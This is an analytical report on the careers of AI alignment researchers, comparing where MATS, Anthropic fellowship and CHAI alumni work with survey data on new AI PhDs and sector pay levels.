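The similar numbers in the "in safety" column are weaker evidence than they look, because four of the five rows describe MATS alumni, partly the same people, and the fifth draws a third of its sample from MATS. The definitions are also broad enough to include salaried researchers, doctoral students and people living on grants that are about to end. The column is evidence that most alumni stay in the field for at least the first few years, but readers can't use it to rank the programs.

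At least five people from an Anthropic fellowship cohort of 10 to 15 joined Anthropic, while one of the 18 MATS alumni in the extension follow-up joined any frontier company. The difference is probably not due to chance, even with groups this small. Its cause is less certain, because Anthropic selected its fellows with its own needs in mind, and the first of them finished more than a year after the MATS group, in a different job market.

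The contrast between MATS's 22% at companies and Clay's nonprofit majority is little evidence of a difference between the programs. MATS is mostly technical, while a third of the people in Clay's sample trained for policy or journalism. Both figures could also be true of the same group. If 22% of all alumni work at companies, a majority of the rest, or even of everyone in safety, could still work at nonprofits.

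A final objection to every row is that it counts all alumni equally, whatever their ability. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that most of the field's talent, weighted by quality, already works at the leading AI companies. If the companies hire the strongest 20% of alumni, other employers lose more than 20% of the talent. The programs have data that could test this, such as mentors' ratings and application scores. Comparing the ratings of alumni at companies with those of alumni at nonprofits would show whether the companies get the strongest people, and would also help to separate alumni who turned companies down from those who never had an offer.

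## Where alignment PhD graduates work

No official survey has a category for alignment PhDs, but universities and funders publish lists that give a partial answer. Of 18 former doctoral students of one well-known alignment group at Berkeley, ten (56%) now work at companies, five at nonprofits and three at universities. By comparison, between 22% and 42% of MATS alumni worked at companies in 2025. The Berkeley figure covers only one group, though, and the list behind it has gaps.

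### What the official surveys record

Two surveys cover new computing PhDs in the United States. NCSES, the federal statistics center for science and engineering, runs one of them, a yearly census of people who finish a research doctorate. Its closest field to alignment is "Artificial intelligence". In 2021, 97% of respondents picked their field from a fixed list, and NCSES assigned existing codes to the rest, so a graduate who typed in "AI alignment" would be counted under AI or some other broad field.

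The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey asks university departments, not graduates, whether new PhDs enter industry or academia. It treats machine learning and AI as one specialty, so it doesn't show where alignment graduates in particular go. That specialty made up 28% of computing doctorates in an earlier year, according to Inside Higher Ed. Coverage is adequate, since the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) reports response rates above 90% for the federal census and averaging 73% for the Taulbee Survey.

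A new category within computer science would still miss alignment researchers whose doctorates are in other fields. Of the 18 Berkeley alumni, one took a doctorate in neuroscience and another in machine ethics.

Doctoral programs could themselves publish figures on where their graduates work. AI4BI CDT, a British center for biomedical AI, does so in *Alumni Destinations*, which shows 42% of alumni in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organizations and 5% in healthcare as of autumn 2025. Those percentages would fit a group of just 19 people. The two British centers closest to alignment, one at York and one at King's College London with Imperial College London, don't appear to publish anything similar.

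### A count of one Berkeley group

The closest existing tally is Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, but it covers alumni of short fellowships and doesn't report PhD graduates separately. A small tally is possible for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), because its *Our People* page lists former members' current posts. In September 2026, the page's alumni section included 15 former PhD students.

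The table below uses the job in the heading above each person's biography, because many of the biographies are years older than the headings. It groups employers by legal form. "Frontier company" here means OpenAI or Google DeepMind, since nobody in the count was at Anthropic. One person at Meta is under "other company", although some people would call Meta a frontier company.

The second column of figures adds a PhD graduate whom CHAI lists under "Affiliates". The third adds two people whom CHAI still lists as students but Berkeley's wider AI lab lists as 2026 graduates (BAIR, 2026).

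| Sector | CHAI alumni section | With the affiliate | With the two 2026 graduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier company | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Other company | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| University | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Government or independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Company share | 47% | 50% | 56% |

The zero for "unknown" is misleading because the count probably leaves out other graduates. CHAI lists 20 current PhD students, seven of whom started in 2019 or 2020. If all seven have finished, the total rises to 25 graduates, and the company share could be between 40% and 68%. The list is also out of date, since it still describes Johannes Treutlein, now at Anthropic, as a first-year student.

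Some of the 18 may not have graduated either. CHAI's biographies still describe two of the five people at nonprofits as PhD students. Without those two, ten of 16 (63%) work at companies.

Even if the 18 were a random sample of alignment PhDs, the true company share could plausibly lie anywhere between 31% and 78%. They aren't a random sample, since they all studied near the San Francisco AI companies and one of CHAI's professors had been a research scientist at OpenAI. Some of them also worked mainly on robotics or planning, so they may not have written alignment theses. The count is good evidence against the claims that nearly all of CHAI's doctoral alumni join frontier companies or that hardly any do, but it can't provide a percentage for the whole field.

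It is also weak evidence about the work people do. Only two of the seven at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have entries that name a safety team. The other five could be doing alignment research, capabilities work or both. All five people at nonprofits work for AI safety organizations, but four of them run or support an organization, as a founder, a director, a research manager and a head of community. A PhD in alignment can therefore lead to a safety career with little hands-on research.

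Four people in the count finished their PhDs by 2020, and three of them are now professors. None of the 14 who finished later now works at a university. A split that sharp would arise by chance about one time in 200, but the pattern was noticed only after the counting, so it is weaker evidence than if it had been predicted beforehand. It may mean that companies and nonprofits have become more attractive to these graduates or have more jobs for them. But some later graduates may still become professors, and any who already have could be among the people missing from the list.

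### The wider Berkeley class of 2026

The BAIR list covers a whole graduating class as it leaves. Of its 37 new PhDs in June 2026, 16 were going to companies, three to postdocs or research fellowships, and one to a faculty post. Another had posts at both a company and a university. Two described their plans too vaguely to classify, and 14 gave no next job. Most of those 14 were looking for work, though one was recruiting for a startup.

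Among the 21 people with clear plans, 76% were going only to companies. Among all 37, the company share could be from 43% to 89%, depending on what the others do and how one counts the joint post. A list from graduation day includes people who haven't found a job, whom an alumni page may leave out.

The class has one alignment PhD or at least five, depending on how alignment is defined. Only one of the 37 uses the phrase "AI safety" to describe their research, and that person was joining Google DeepMind. At least four others describe work on interpreting models, auditing them or testing them for harms, which fits the broad definition used here. Three of those four were going to companies and one to a postdoc.

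### Lists of doctoral fellows

Funders' lists avoid part of this problem because each funder has already decided who counts. They include everyone funded, but rarely show where those people worked later.

The Future of Life Institute names 15 people who have held its Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship in AI existential safety. The first class, in 2022, had eight fellows. Reviewers chose them and one postdoc from almost 100 applicants, according to the institute's *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (2022). The next three classes had three, two and two. The institute lists a later job for only one of the 15, who became an assistant professor. For the other 14 it gives only the university where they studied, so based on this list alone, the share who went to work at companies could be anywhere from 0 to 93%.

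Most of these fellows may not have finished their PhDs, since the funding lasts five years and the first class started in 2022. Treutlein is listed under Berkeley but is no longer there, so a listed university may not be where the person is now.

Even complete results would be hard to generalize from, because the institute's pledge on pay from frontier AI companies probably discourages people who want to work at those companies from applying. The same pledge applies to the four postdocs in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, whose entries list at most a host institution and no later employer.

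The largest of these lists comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which funded 40 people in five classes between 2018 and 2022. It chose them partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, but not all of them were alignment researchers. The seven fellows in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) included one who built a poker-playing AI and another who modeled how people learn language. The class announcements describe what each fellow was doing at the time but not where they went afterwards.

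These lists also overlap. One 2019 fellow and one 2022 fellow are among the CHAI alumni in the table, and Open Philanthropy co-funded some 2022 fellows with the Future of Life Institute. The CHAI count and the two PhD fellowships together cover about 70 different people. A researcher could look them all up in a few days and produce a much better tally than any that exists now.

### Leaving early and company jobs during the PhD

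PhD students have more time to leave for a better-paid job than participants in a 10-week program, which is usually over before an offer arrives. Doctoral students may spend up to seven years on stipends of about $40,000, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Treutlein was at Anthropic about two years after starting at Berkeley.

A count of graduates omits students who leave early. Suppose 20 students start, four leave for companies and 16 finish, eight of whom then join companies. Half of the graduates joined companies, but 60% of everyone who started did. The second figure is the better measure of where alignment-trained people end up, and it requires a list of entrants, such as the fellowship classes.

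Many students also work for companies before they finish their PhDs. An internship lets the student and the employer try each other out, as Anthropic's fellowship does, and can lead to a job offer. At least four of the 15 fellows in Open Philanthropy's first two classes had already worked or studied at a large AI company when they received the fellowship. One in the 2018 class was a research scientist at DeepMind while studying at Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists a student researcher at Google Brain and someone finishing a residency at Facebook's AI lab.

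None of the lists records how many internships led to job offers. As with Anthropic's fellowship, a high offer rate wouldn't show that the internships had changed anyone's plans. Company experience also doesn't guarantee a research post. One of Berkeley's 2026 graduates was the technical lead for voice modeling at the games company Roblox but was still looking for a research post.

### Postdocs and first jobs

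A postdoc is a temporary research job, often taken between a PhD and a permanent post. In a count of first jobs, it looks like a university career, even if the person leaves a year or two later.

We can compare early jobs with current ones for six people named in CHAI's old announcements. CHAI (2020) reported that three PhD students had accepted positions at MIT, Princeton and DeepMind. In May 2021, CHAI (2021) announced that two graduates were starting postdocs at Cornell and Stanford, and in September CHAI (2021) announced that another was joining Cruise, a self-driving car company.

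At that point, four of the six were heading to universities and two to companies. By September 2026, two were at universities, three at companies and one at a nonprofit. Both people who had taken postdocs had left academia. One runs a company and the other works at the nonprofit FAR AI.

Some researchers move into universities or stay there. The Princeton professor was previously a research scientist at Waymo, another self-driving car company. Of the three former postdocs in CHAI's alumni section, two are now assistant professors and one is at Google DeepMind.

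### Joint posts

Senior researchers often have more than one employer, which is rarer among people who have just finished a short program. One of Berkeley's 2026 graduates was joining both Amazon as a research scientist and the University of Chicago as a faculty member. Counting half a person in each sector keeps the total at 100% but looks odd in a small table. Recording only the main employer is simpler, but BAIR doesn't report how this graduate will divide their time, so the main employer is unclear.

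A researcher's main employer may also differ from the one a reader would expect. CHAI's staff include a part-time research scientist who works mostly away from Berkeley, as chief executive of Encultured AI. Someone working from CHAI's list would count this person under universities, but they belong under companies by the main-employer rule. In a group of 18, moving one person between categories changes the company share by nearly six percentage points.

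Funding can also make a job hard to classify. STAI CDT's *Student News* describes a doctoral student in London who was starting a postdoc on a project funded by the UK AI Security Institute. If a university employs this researcher, the job belongs under universities, even though a government body funds the work and may influence its topic. A separate column for the funder would keep that information without counting the researcher twice.

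### When a university is only a stage

Many program alumni go on to a PhD, including four of the 18 people in MATS's follow-up on its spring 2024 extension. Counting them under "university" can understate the share of a program's alumni who will eventually work at companies.

If 20% of a program's alumni are PhD students and half of them later join companies, the share of alumni at companies will rise by ten percentage points, assuming everyone else stays where they are. A program can reduce the confusion by reporting PhD students, postdocs and permanent university staff separately, and by following up with the first two groups when their current positions end.

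## How the pattern compares with new AI PhDs in general

New AI PhDs join companies much more often than MATS alumni do. About 65% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2024, while 22% to 42% of MATS alumni worked at companies in 2025. But most MATS alumni have no PhD, and many work at nonprofits, which the survey of new PhDs doesn't have a category for. Among the alignment PhDs from one Berkeley group, 56% now work at companies, which is much closer to the 65% for new AI PhDs.

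### The Taulbee Survey and the AI Index

The best evidence on new AI PhDs comes from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends to computing departments in the United States and Canada every year. Each department reports the PhDs it awarded in the previous academic year, including the graduates' specialties and the type of job they took. The *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers people who finished in 2024–25, and departments answered it between October 2025 and February 2026.

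Alignment programs have nothing comparable to CRA's figures on new AI PhDs. Those figures go back to 2010, and they don't depend on graduates answering emails, because a department can report any job it has heard about. However, many departments don't take part. The response rate fell from 64% in 2020 to 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in 2025 only because CRA invited 226 departments instead of 314, and the number that responded fell from 157 to 141. CRA warns that larger, research-intensive departments may respond more consistently than others, so a change in which departments respond can look like a trend.

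The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It uses Taulbee Survey data on PhD graduates who specialize in AI to show how many went into industry, academia and government each year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 442 such graduates for 2024. The definition is narrow, and federal data in the same chapter show about 6,000 new PhDs that year in "AI software" subjects, a category that includes applied mathematics. The 442 presumably also leave out graduates whose jobs their departments didn't know.

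### The rise to 77% and the fall to 65%

The table gives selected years from the AI Index chart. The government numbers are the total minus the other two sectors.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 6 | 154 | 66% |
| 2013 | 74 | 51 | 7 | 132 | 56% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 201 | 67% |
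| 2019 | 180 | 65 | 4 | 249 | 72% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 281 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

In 2010, new AI PhDs split almost evenly between industry and academia. Over the next 12 years, the yearly total grew by 208, while the number going into industry grew by 204. Academia took 79 people in 2022, only seven more than in 2010.

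After 2022 the pattern reversed. The total grew by another 80 in two years, but industry took only eight of them, while academia took 66 and government six. Companies took about the same number of AI PhDs as before from a larger class, so their share fell by 12 percentage points.

The numbers don't show why this happened. Companies may have had too few openings, so some of the 145 people who went into academia in 2024 may have wanted a company job but not received an offer. More graduates may also have wanted to stay in academia. The same uncertainty applies to MATS alumni at nonprofits.

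Stanford HAI describes the change inconsistently. The number of new AI PhDs going to industry stayed flat, and academia took about 83% of the growth, but the chapter's highlights state that industry's share "has stayed flat" and that academia took all of the growth. The online summary, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), repeats both mistakes. The chapter's main text correctly gives the fall in industry's share from 77% to 65%, but adds that academia's share nearly doubled. That share rose by half, from 22% to 33%, while the number of academic jobs nearly doubled. The highlights therefore omit the largest change in the series since 2010.

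That last claim needs care: 

it is true only of falls. The industry share rose by 18 points in a single year, from 48% in 2011 to 66% in 2012, then dropped by almost ten points in 2013. In classes of 130 to 150 people, a couple of dozen graduates can move the share a long way. The fall after 2022 involved larger classes and lasted two years, so it is less likely to be noise.

The same report gives two industry shares for 2024, 65% and 62.75%. The 65% is 288 of the 442 people who went into industry, academia or government. The 62.75% is 288 of a larger total that includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in the survey's "other" category. That total must be 459, which means there were 17 of these people. The 2022 figure of 77% leaves out these categories, so comparing it with 62.75% instead of 65% would overstate the fall by more than two points.

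Stanford HAI argues that the fall challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from academia, but the survey is limited evidence for this because it covers only first jobs. It misses postdocs who later join companies. It also misses professors who leave for companies, who are a large part of what people mean by a brain drain.

### The rebound in 2025

The fall could also have come from a change in which departments responded, since the number of respondents dropped from 182 in 2022 to 157 in 2024. CRA's *Doctoral Programs* avoids this problem by following 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Its figures cover US-awarded PhDs in all areas of computing, not just AI.

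| Year | Share going to industry, fixed group of departments |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 60.4% |
| 2022 | 63.1% |
| 2023 | 60.0% |
| 2024 | 54.8% |
| 2025 | 61.4% |

The share fell by about eight points between 2022 and 2024 even when comparing the same departments, so the fall in the AI figures was probably real. But about four fifths of the fall reversed within a year. Academia's share peaked at 40.1% in 2024 and fell back to 33.1% in 2025.

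The rebound looks larger in numbers of people. Most PhDs in these departments are in computer science, and the departments awarded 16% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. If they knew where a similar proportion of graduates went in both years, the number going to companies rose by about 30%, while the number going into academia fell slightly. The opposite happened to AI PhDs between 2022 and 2024.

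There is no 2025 figure for AI PhDs alone because CRA's new report lists graduates' specialties and types of employment separately, where it used to combine them in one table. In 2024, the industry share was about eight percentage points higher for AI PhDs than for the fixed group. If that gap persisted, about 69% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2025. This is a rough estimate, since the AI figures also include Canada and departments outside the fixed group.

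The 65% industry share for new AI PhDs in 2024 seems a low benchmark for alignment, since the share was between 69% and 77% in the five years before. Comparing alignment alumni only with the class of 2024 may understate how much they differ from new AI PhDs in general.

Missing data are a bigger problem for estimating the level of the industry share than its trend. Among all departments that responded in 2025, 935 of the 1,515 US-awarded PhDs with known outcomes went into industry, or 61.7%. The departments didn't know what had happened to another 578, so the share of all 2,093 who went into industry could be anywhere from about 45%, if none of the 578 did, to about 72%, if all of them did.

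The 28 points between these bounds are more than three times the size of the dip, so the dip could have come from departments losing track of different kinds of graduates in different years. That seems unlikely, because the reasons for losing touch probably don't change much from year to year, and steady errors affect the level of the industry share more than its trend. Departments probably hear about academic jobs more reliably than about company jobs, since professors write references for the academic ones. If so, the true industry share is somewhat higher than 61.7%.

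### Matching MATS alumni with new PhDs

Ryan Kidd gave a breakdown of MATS alumni under *AI safety undervalues founders*. It can be interpreted in three ways, depending on how many of the alumni outside AI safety also work for companies.

| Reading of the MATS figures | Share of alumni at companies | Gap from 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Only the alumni in company safety jobs | 22% | 43 points |
| Also everyone in capabilities work | 32% | 33 points |
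| Also everyone in neither safety nor capabilities | 42% | 23 points |

The gap is too large to come from uncertainty about the split alone, but it could come from differences between the groups.

The most obvious difference is in degrees. Everyone in the Taulbee figures has just finished a PhD, but only 20% of respondents to the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* had one. Another 40% had a master's degree and 40% a bachelor's. These respondents came from the first four programs, so the mix may have changed since.

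Suppose that 20% of the alumni in the 2025 count had PhDs and that 65% of those worked at companies, as in the general figures. They would make up 13 points of the MATS company share. The remaining 9 to 29 points would come from alumni without PhDs, of whom 11% to 36% would be at companies. Nothing in the published data rules this out. PhD holders are such a small part of the group that the MATS figures are compatible with all or none of them working at companies.

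It isn't clear whether the difference in degrees raises or lowers the share of people working at companies. People without a PhD can rarely get a postdoc or a faculty job, which should make them more likely to work at companies. But some of them start a PhD, which puts them under universities in a count of MATS alumni, while the Taulbee Survey wouldn't record where they work until they had graduated.

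Region also affects the comparison. Of the US-awarded PhDs in 2025 whose location CRA knew, 93% stayed in the United States. MATS also works from London, where its alumni can join the UK AI Security Institute. Only 2% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into government in 2024. A British comparison group might have a lower industry share, but Google DeepMind is also in London, so the group's public-sector share wouldn't necessarily be higher. MATS would need to publish its alumni's employers by country to show the effect of region.

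The two counts also cover different career stages. Taulbee figures describe first jobs, usually within about a year of graduation. MATS's 2025 count covered people who had finished roughly one to three and a half years earlier, so it is closer to a snapshot of where they were working at the time than a record of the first jobs they took.

The closest data to a first-job count comes from MATS's follow-up on its spring 2024 extension. Of the 18 respondents, 13 were independent researchers, PhD students or out of work, so at most five (28%) were at companies. Comparing both groups by first job would therefore probably widen the gap.

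However, the AI Index's 65% figure doesn't count people who are self-employed or unemployed, and nobody it counts is still a student. Applying the same rules to the extension group would leave only five people, too few to give a meaningful share.

Applying those rules to the larger 2025 count is more useful. MATS hasn't published how many of these alumni were students, independent or out of work, but we can estimate the maximum. In 2025, MATS reported more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and similar organizations. If the count covered at most 350 people, at least 57% of them had an employer in the field. Under the highest reading in the table, another 20% worked at companies outside safety. That leaves at most 23% to remove, and removing all of them would raise the company share from 42% to about 55%.

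That is still ten points below the figure for new AI PhDs, even with the most favorable value assumed at every step, so students and independent researchers can account for only part of the gap.

### Where nonprofits go in the comparison

Nonprofits could account for the rest. In the Taulbee Survey, a department can put a graduate under academia, industry, government, "Other/Self-Employed" or unemployed, and none of these fits someone who joins METR or Redwood Research well. The department might choose "industry", because the job is neither academic nor governmental, or "Other/Self-Employed".

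The "other" category is too small to include many nonprofit jobs. It held 2.4% of US-awarded computing PhDs with known outcomes in 2025. Among AI PhDs in 2024, only 17 were outside the three main sectors, including those without work. Either nonprofits hire very few new AI PhDs, or departments report many of those hires as industry or academia.

The way nonprofits are categorized makes little difference to the general figures if they hire few AI PhDs, but it makes a large difference for alignment. The table below shows the effect on MATS alumni and on the 18 former PhD students of CHAI, the Berkeley group, five of whom work at nonprofits. The share of MATS alumni who did safety work outside companies was 58%. The table assumes that half of these, or 29% of all alumni, were at nonprofits, but the real number is unknown.

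| Treatment of nonprofit jobs | MATS alumni | CHAI PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| A category of their own | 22–42% | 56% |
| Left out of the count | 31–59% | 77% |
| Counted as industry | 51–71% | 83% |

If departments counted nonprofit jobs as industry, the range for MATS alumni would include 65%, and the gap could disappear. CHAI's share would be well above the general figure. These researchers can therefore seem either less or more likely than other AI researchers to go into industry, because CRA lets each department decide how to classify nonprofit jobs.

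The 29% may be too low, since Clay estimated that most fellowship alumni in AI safety work at nonprofits. However, that sample included many policy people. If 40% of MATS alumni were at nonprofits, between 62% and 82% would count as "industry" under the broadest definition.

### Whether alignment researchers are less likely to join companies

MATS alumni as a whole work at for-profit companies less often than new AI PhDs. That is true under every reading of the published split, and missing data probably wouldn't change it. If departments lost track of 28% of new AI PhDs in 2024, as they did with computing PhDs in 2025, the share in industry was at least about 45%. For MATS alumni it was at most 42%, although MATS hasn't published how many alumni it couldn't trace.

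New AI PhDs are one and a half to three times as likely as MATS alumni to work at a company. This is some evidence against the view that MATS mainly recruits and trains machine-learning talent for "the labs", which a commenter under *AI safety undervalues founders* attributed to skeptics of the program. But a skeptic could reply that scarce safety funding pays for MATS, so even 22% is a lot of subsidized recruitment for companies that can afford their own.

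The comparison is much weaker evidence that studying alignment keeps people out of companies. A better test would compare people with the same degree from the same place, some of whom had worked on alignment. The closest match is between CHAI's former PhD students and the wider class of 2026 at Berkeley's AI lab. Of the 21 people in that class with clear plans, 76% were going only to companies, compared with 56% of the CHAI group.

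Without the five people at nonprofits, however, ten of the other 13 CHAI graduates (77%) work at companies. These 13 ended up at companies rather than universities about as often as the rest of Berkeley's AI graduates. The groups are tiny, two people are in both, and the CHAI figures describe current jobs while the class list describes first ones. Still, the difference between the groups comes from the graduates at nonprofits, and I see no sign here that alignment PhDs avoid companies in general.

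Whether that makes the difference real depends on the purpose of the comparison. For a funder who wants more skilled people outside the companies, the difference is real, because a researcher at a nonprofit is outside the companies however a survey classifies the job. For that purpose, nonprofits need their own category, and alignment researchers look less likely to go into industry than AI researchers in general.

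It is hard to tell from the company share alone whether alignment researchers care less about pay than other AI PhDs, because the two groups have different options. Most AI PhDs choose between companies and universities, perhaps with a few government jobs. Alignment researchers can also work at nonprofits dedicated to the work they trained for, which exist largely because philanthropists fund them. A computer-vision researcher might accept lower pay for a similar job but never get the chance. A lower company share can therefore reflect where donors spend their money as much as what researchers want.

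Alignment researchers may also differ from other new AI PhDs in where they are willing to work. People often enter alignment because they worry about the risks of advanced AI, and some think that working for a frontier company increases those risks. Those who do might avoid companies even if there were no nonprofits to join. The CHAI figures don't suggest a strong effect, but 18 people are too few to rule it out, and PhD students who strongly objected to the companies may have gone to other groups.

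On the current evidence, the availability of nonprofit jobs and the differences between the groups probably explain most of the gap between MATS alumni and new AI PhDs. A cut in grants would be a useful test. If many alignment researchers then moved to companies, that would mean the lower company share had depended on funding. If they moved to universities or left research instead, their own preferences would be a better explanation.

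MATS could make a better comparison by taking only the alumni who already had a PhD, recording the first job each of them took after the program, and reporting nonprofits separately. About a fifth of its alumni hold doctorates, so that would be around 100 people, more than five times as many as in the CHAI count. CRA could help by adding a nonprofit category to its survey and publishing jobs by specialty again.

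## What each sector pays

Companies pay AI researchers more than universities do, especially at the top. In 2021 the top 1% of AI researchers in American industry earned at least $1.94 million a year, about five times as much as the top 1% at universities. On average, researchers in industry earned about one and a half times as much as those at universities. In 2026 Anthropic advertised alignment jobs with salaries of $350,000 to $500,000 plus equity, which can end up worth far more than the salary or nothing.

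### AI researchers' pay in Census records

The best pay data cover AI researchers in general, not alignment researchers specifically. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked published papers to US Census Bureau job records and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The records contain earnings that employers report for unemployment insurance, so they include people who have stopped publishing or would never answer a survey. Authors were identified by name, employer and location, which worked for 63% of the author–paper pairs attempted.

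The definitions are broad. An AI researcher is anyone whose most common publication topic is machine learning, computer vision, data science or a similar field, so a student who published one such paper and then became an ordinary software engineer still counts. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education, including nonprofits.

The share of these researchers in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. This share covers all of the researchers, not just new ones, and its closeness to the 65% of new AI PhDs who went into industry in 2024 is a coincidence. The number at universities also grew, from about 3,800 around 2000 to 12,000 around 2020, while the number in industry grew from 3,500 to 22,500.

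The pay gap grew mainly among the highest earners. The table gives yearly earnings in 2015 dollars. The averages compare 2001–2010 with 2011–2021, and the other two rows compare 2001 with 2021.

| Group | Industry, earlier | Industry, later | Universities, earlier | Universities, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, women | $88,000 | $113,000 | $79,000 | $77,000 |
| Average, men | $120,000 | $158,000 | $99,000 | $93,000 |
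| Entry to the top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 | $183,500 | $185,700 |
| Entry to the top 1% | $595,000 | $1,940,000 | $301,000 | $392,000 |

In the later period, men in industry earned 1.7 times as much as men at universities, and women in industry earned 1.5 times as much as women at universities. The ratio of industry to university pay was 2.8 at the threshold for the top 10% and 4.9 at the threshold for the top 1%. The gap at the top 1% threshold grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million. It rose by about 400% among AI researchers, compared with 75% among scientists in all fields.

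The averages are lower than ordinary ones because Akcigit and colleagues averaged the logarithms of people's earnings. By this method, salaries of $100,000 and $400,000 average $200,000 instead of $250,000. This suits a question about typical pay because a few very high salaries affect the result less.

The university averages also include PhD students and part-time teachers, whose numbers grew with the field. Average academic pay in AI rose from $73,000 in 2001 to $87,000 in 2021, but fell 22% after adjusting for inflation. Average faculty pay across all subjects fell by less than 1% in real terms over the same years, according to national statistics. Most of the drop in AI is therefore probably due to more students in the data, and the pay gap between a company researcher and a professor is smaller than the averages suggest.

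### Researchers who left universities

Moves from universities to industry became more common as the pay gap widened. The yearly rate rose from 2.2% around 2010 to 3.4% by 2021. Young researchers accounted for most of the increase. The rate rose from 4.4% to 6.6% among those under 40, and from 0.8% to 1.1% among older researchers. About 70% of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

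These moves explain only part of industry's growth. If about 3% of roughly 10,000 university researchers left each year, about 3,000 would leave in a decade, but the number in industry rose by more than 10,000 between 2010 and 2020. The rest must have come from other groups, such as graduates whose stipends never appeared in the job records, immigrants, and people who published their first paper at a company.

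After 2017, the yearly rate at which young researchers moved to established firms (those at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the rise to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google researchers published it in 2017, and it favored companies with a lot of data and computing power. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so some of the rise may come from Google changing category. OpenAI and Anthropic were both too young to count as established firms, so the finding doesn't show that researchers avoided companies like them.

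The team measured what people gained by leaving academia by comparing researchers who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with researchers of the same age and field who moved between universities. Both groups had chosen to change jobs, so they were more alike than people who left and people who stayed. Three years after the move, the earnings of those who went to industry had risen by 63% relative to the comparison group. Among scientists in all fields, the equivalent increase was 23%.

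People who left ended up earning only about 3% more than those who changed universities, although their pay rose 63% relative to that group. Two years before the move, they had earned about 37% less. This suggests that many of them were PhD students or postdocs and few were giving up a professor's salary, while more of the comparison group already had faculty jobs. The 3% is a rough figure because it uses simple averages that don't adjust for age.

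They also published much less. Before the move they wrote about two papers a year. Three years after moving, their output had fallen by 65% relative to the comparison group, or more than one paper a year. Their chance of publishing anything in a given year, initially 65%, fell by 30 percentage points. Patents rose by 530%, but only from 0.06 per person a year to about 0.4. The patent estimate is imprecise, and the true increase could be anywhere from about double to 18 times.

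These results apply only to people who settled in industry. The comparison leaves out anyone who went back to a university within about three years of leaving, and they may have gained less.

The main problem with using the study to estimate pay in 2026 is that its data end in 2021, the year Anthropic started. The data include money from vested shares and exercised options but leave out unexercised options and any later rise in the value of shares that people kept, so they understate industry pay.

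The records also omit some of what academics earn. Between 2017 and 2021, 11.5% of university AI researchers had a second job outside higher education, up from 9.9% in 2001–2016. These figures exclude most consulting, because companies don't report consultants' fees for unemployment insurance. A professor who consults for an AI company may therefore have given up less money by staying than the salary gap suggests.

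### Salaries and stipends in 2026

Job postings are more informative about alignment in particular, because the employer names both the role and the salary. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) lists a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 in San Francisco, plus equity. The work includes testing whether safety techniques hold up against a model trained to subvert them. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience and some AI research experience, but doesn't require a PhD. The experience requirements rule out some recent graduates of training programs, as several participants in MATS's spring 2024 extension had feared.

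The salary range has narrowed since 2024, when an earlier version of the posting, *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, listed $280,000 to $600,000. The bottom rose by a quarter and the top fell by a sixth, so less senior hires gained the most. Equity may have made up for the lower top salary.

Anthropic doesn't seem to pay alignment researchers less than its other researchers. It offered $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity for another research post, where alignment research experience was an advantage but not a requirement. Two postings are too few to establish how the whole company pays.

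| Post or program | Date and place | Level | Pay | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | March 2026, San Francisco | Experienced engineers and researchers | Salary plus equity | $350,000–500,000 before equity |
| Venture-backed startups | March 2026, US | Software engineers, median offer | Salary, often plus equity | $200,000 before equity |
| Anthropic fellowship | 2026 | No PhD or publications needed | $3,850 a week for four months | $200,000 |
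| Universities | 2021, US | AI researchers, including students | Salary | $87,000 |
| MATS | 2026, Berkeley and London | No machine-learning experience needed | $5,000 a month for 10–12 weeks | $60,000 |
| PhD | 2025, US | Doctoral students | Stipend | About $40,000 |

The startup figure comes from Fortune (2026), which cites Levels.fyi, a site where employees report their pay. The figure covers software engineers of all kinds, so it is only a guide to the pay a safety startup has to compete with. Some new computer science graduates had offers above $300,000.

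AI startups that have already raised a lot of money pay more. According to Carta's *How AI is changing the compensation game for VC-backed startups*, a machine-learning engineer between the 80th and 95th percentiles of pay at an AI startup worth more than $500 million earns $320,000 and receives 0.146% of the company. Most engineers at such startups get less. At a $500 million valuation, the 0.146% stake would be worth $730,000, or about $180,000 a year over four years.

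A MATS fellow receives about $14,000 for 12 weeks. An Anthropic fellow receives about $67,000 for four months, which is more than three times as much per month. At an annual rate, the Anthropic stipend matches the median salary offer at a startup and is more than double the 2021 average for university AI researchers, but it lasts only four months and includes no equity.

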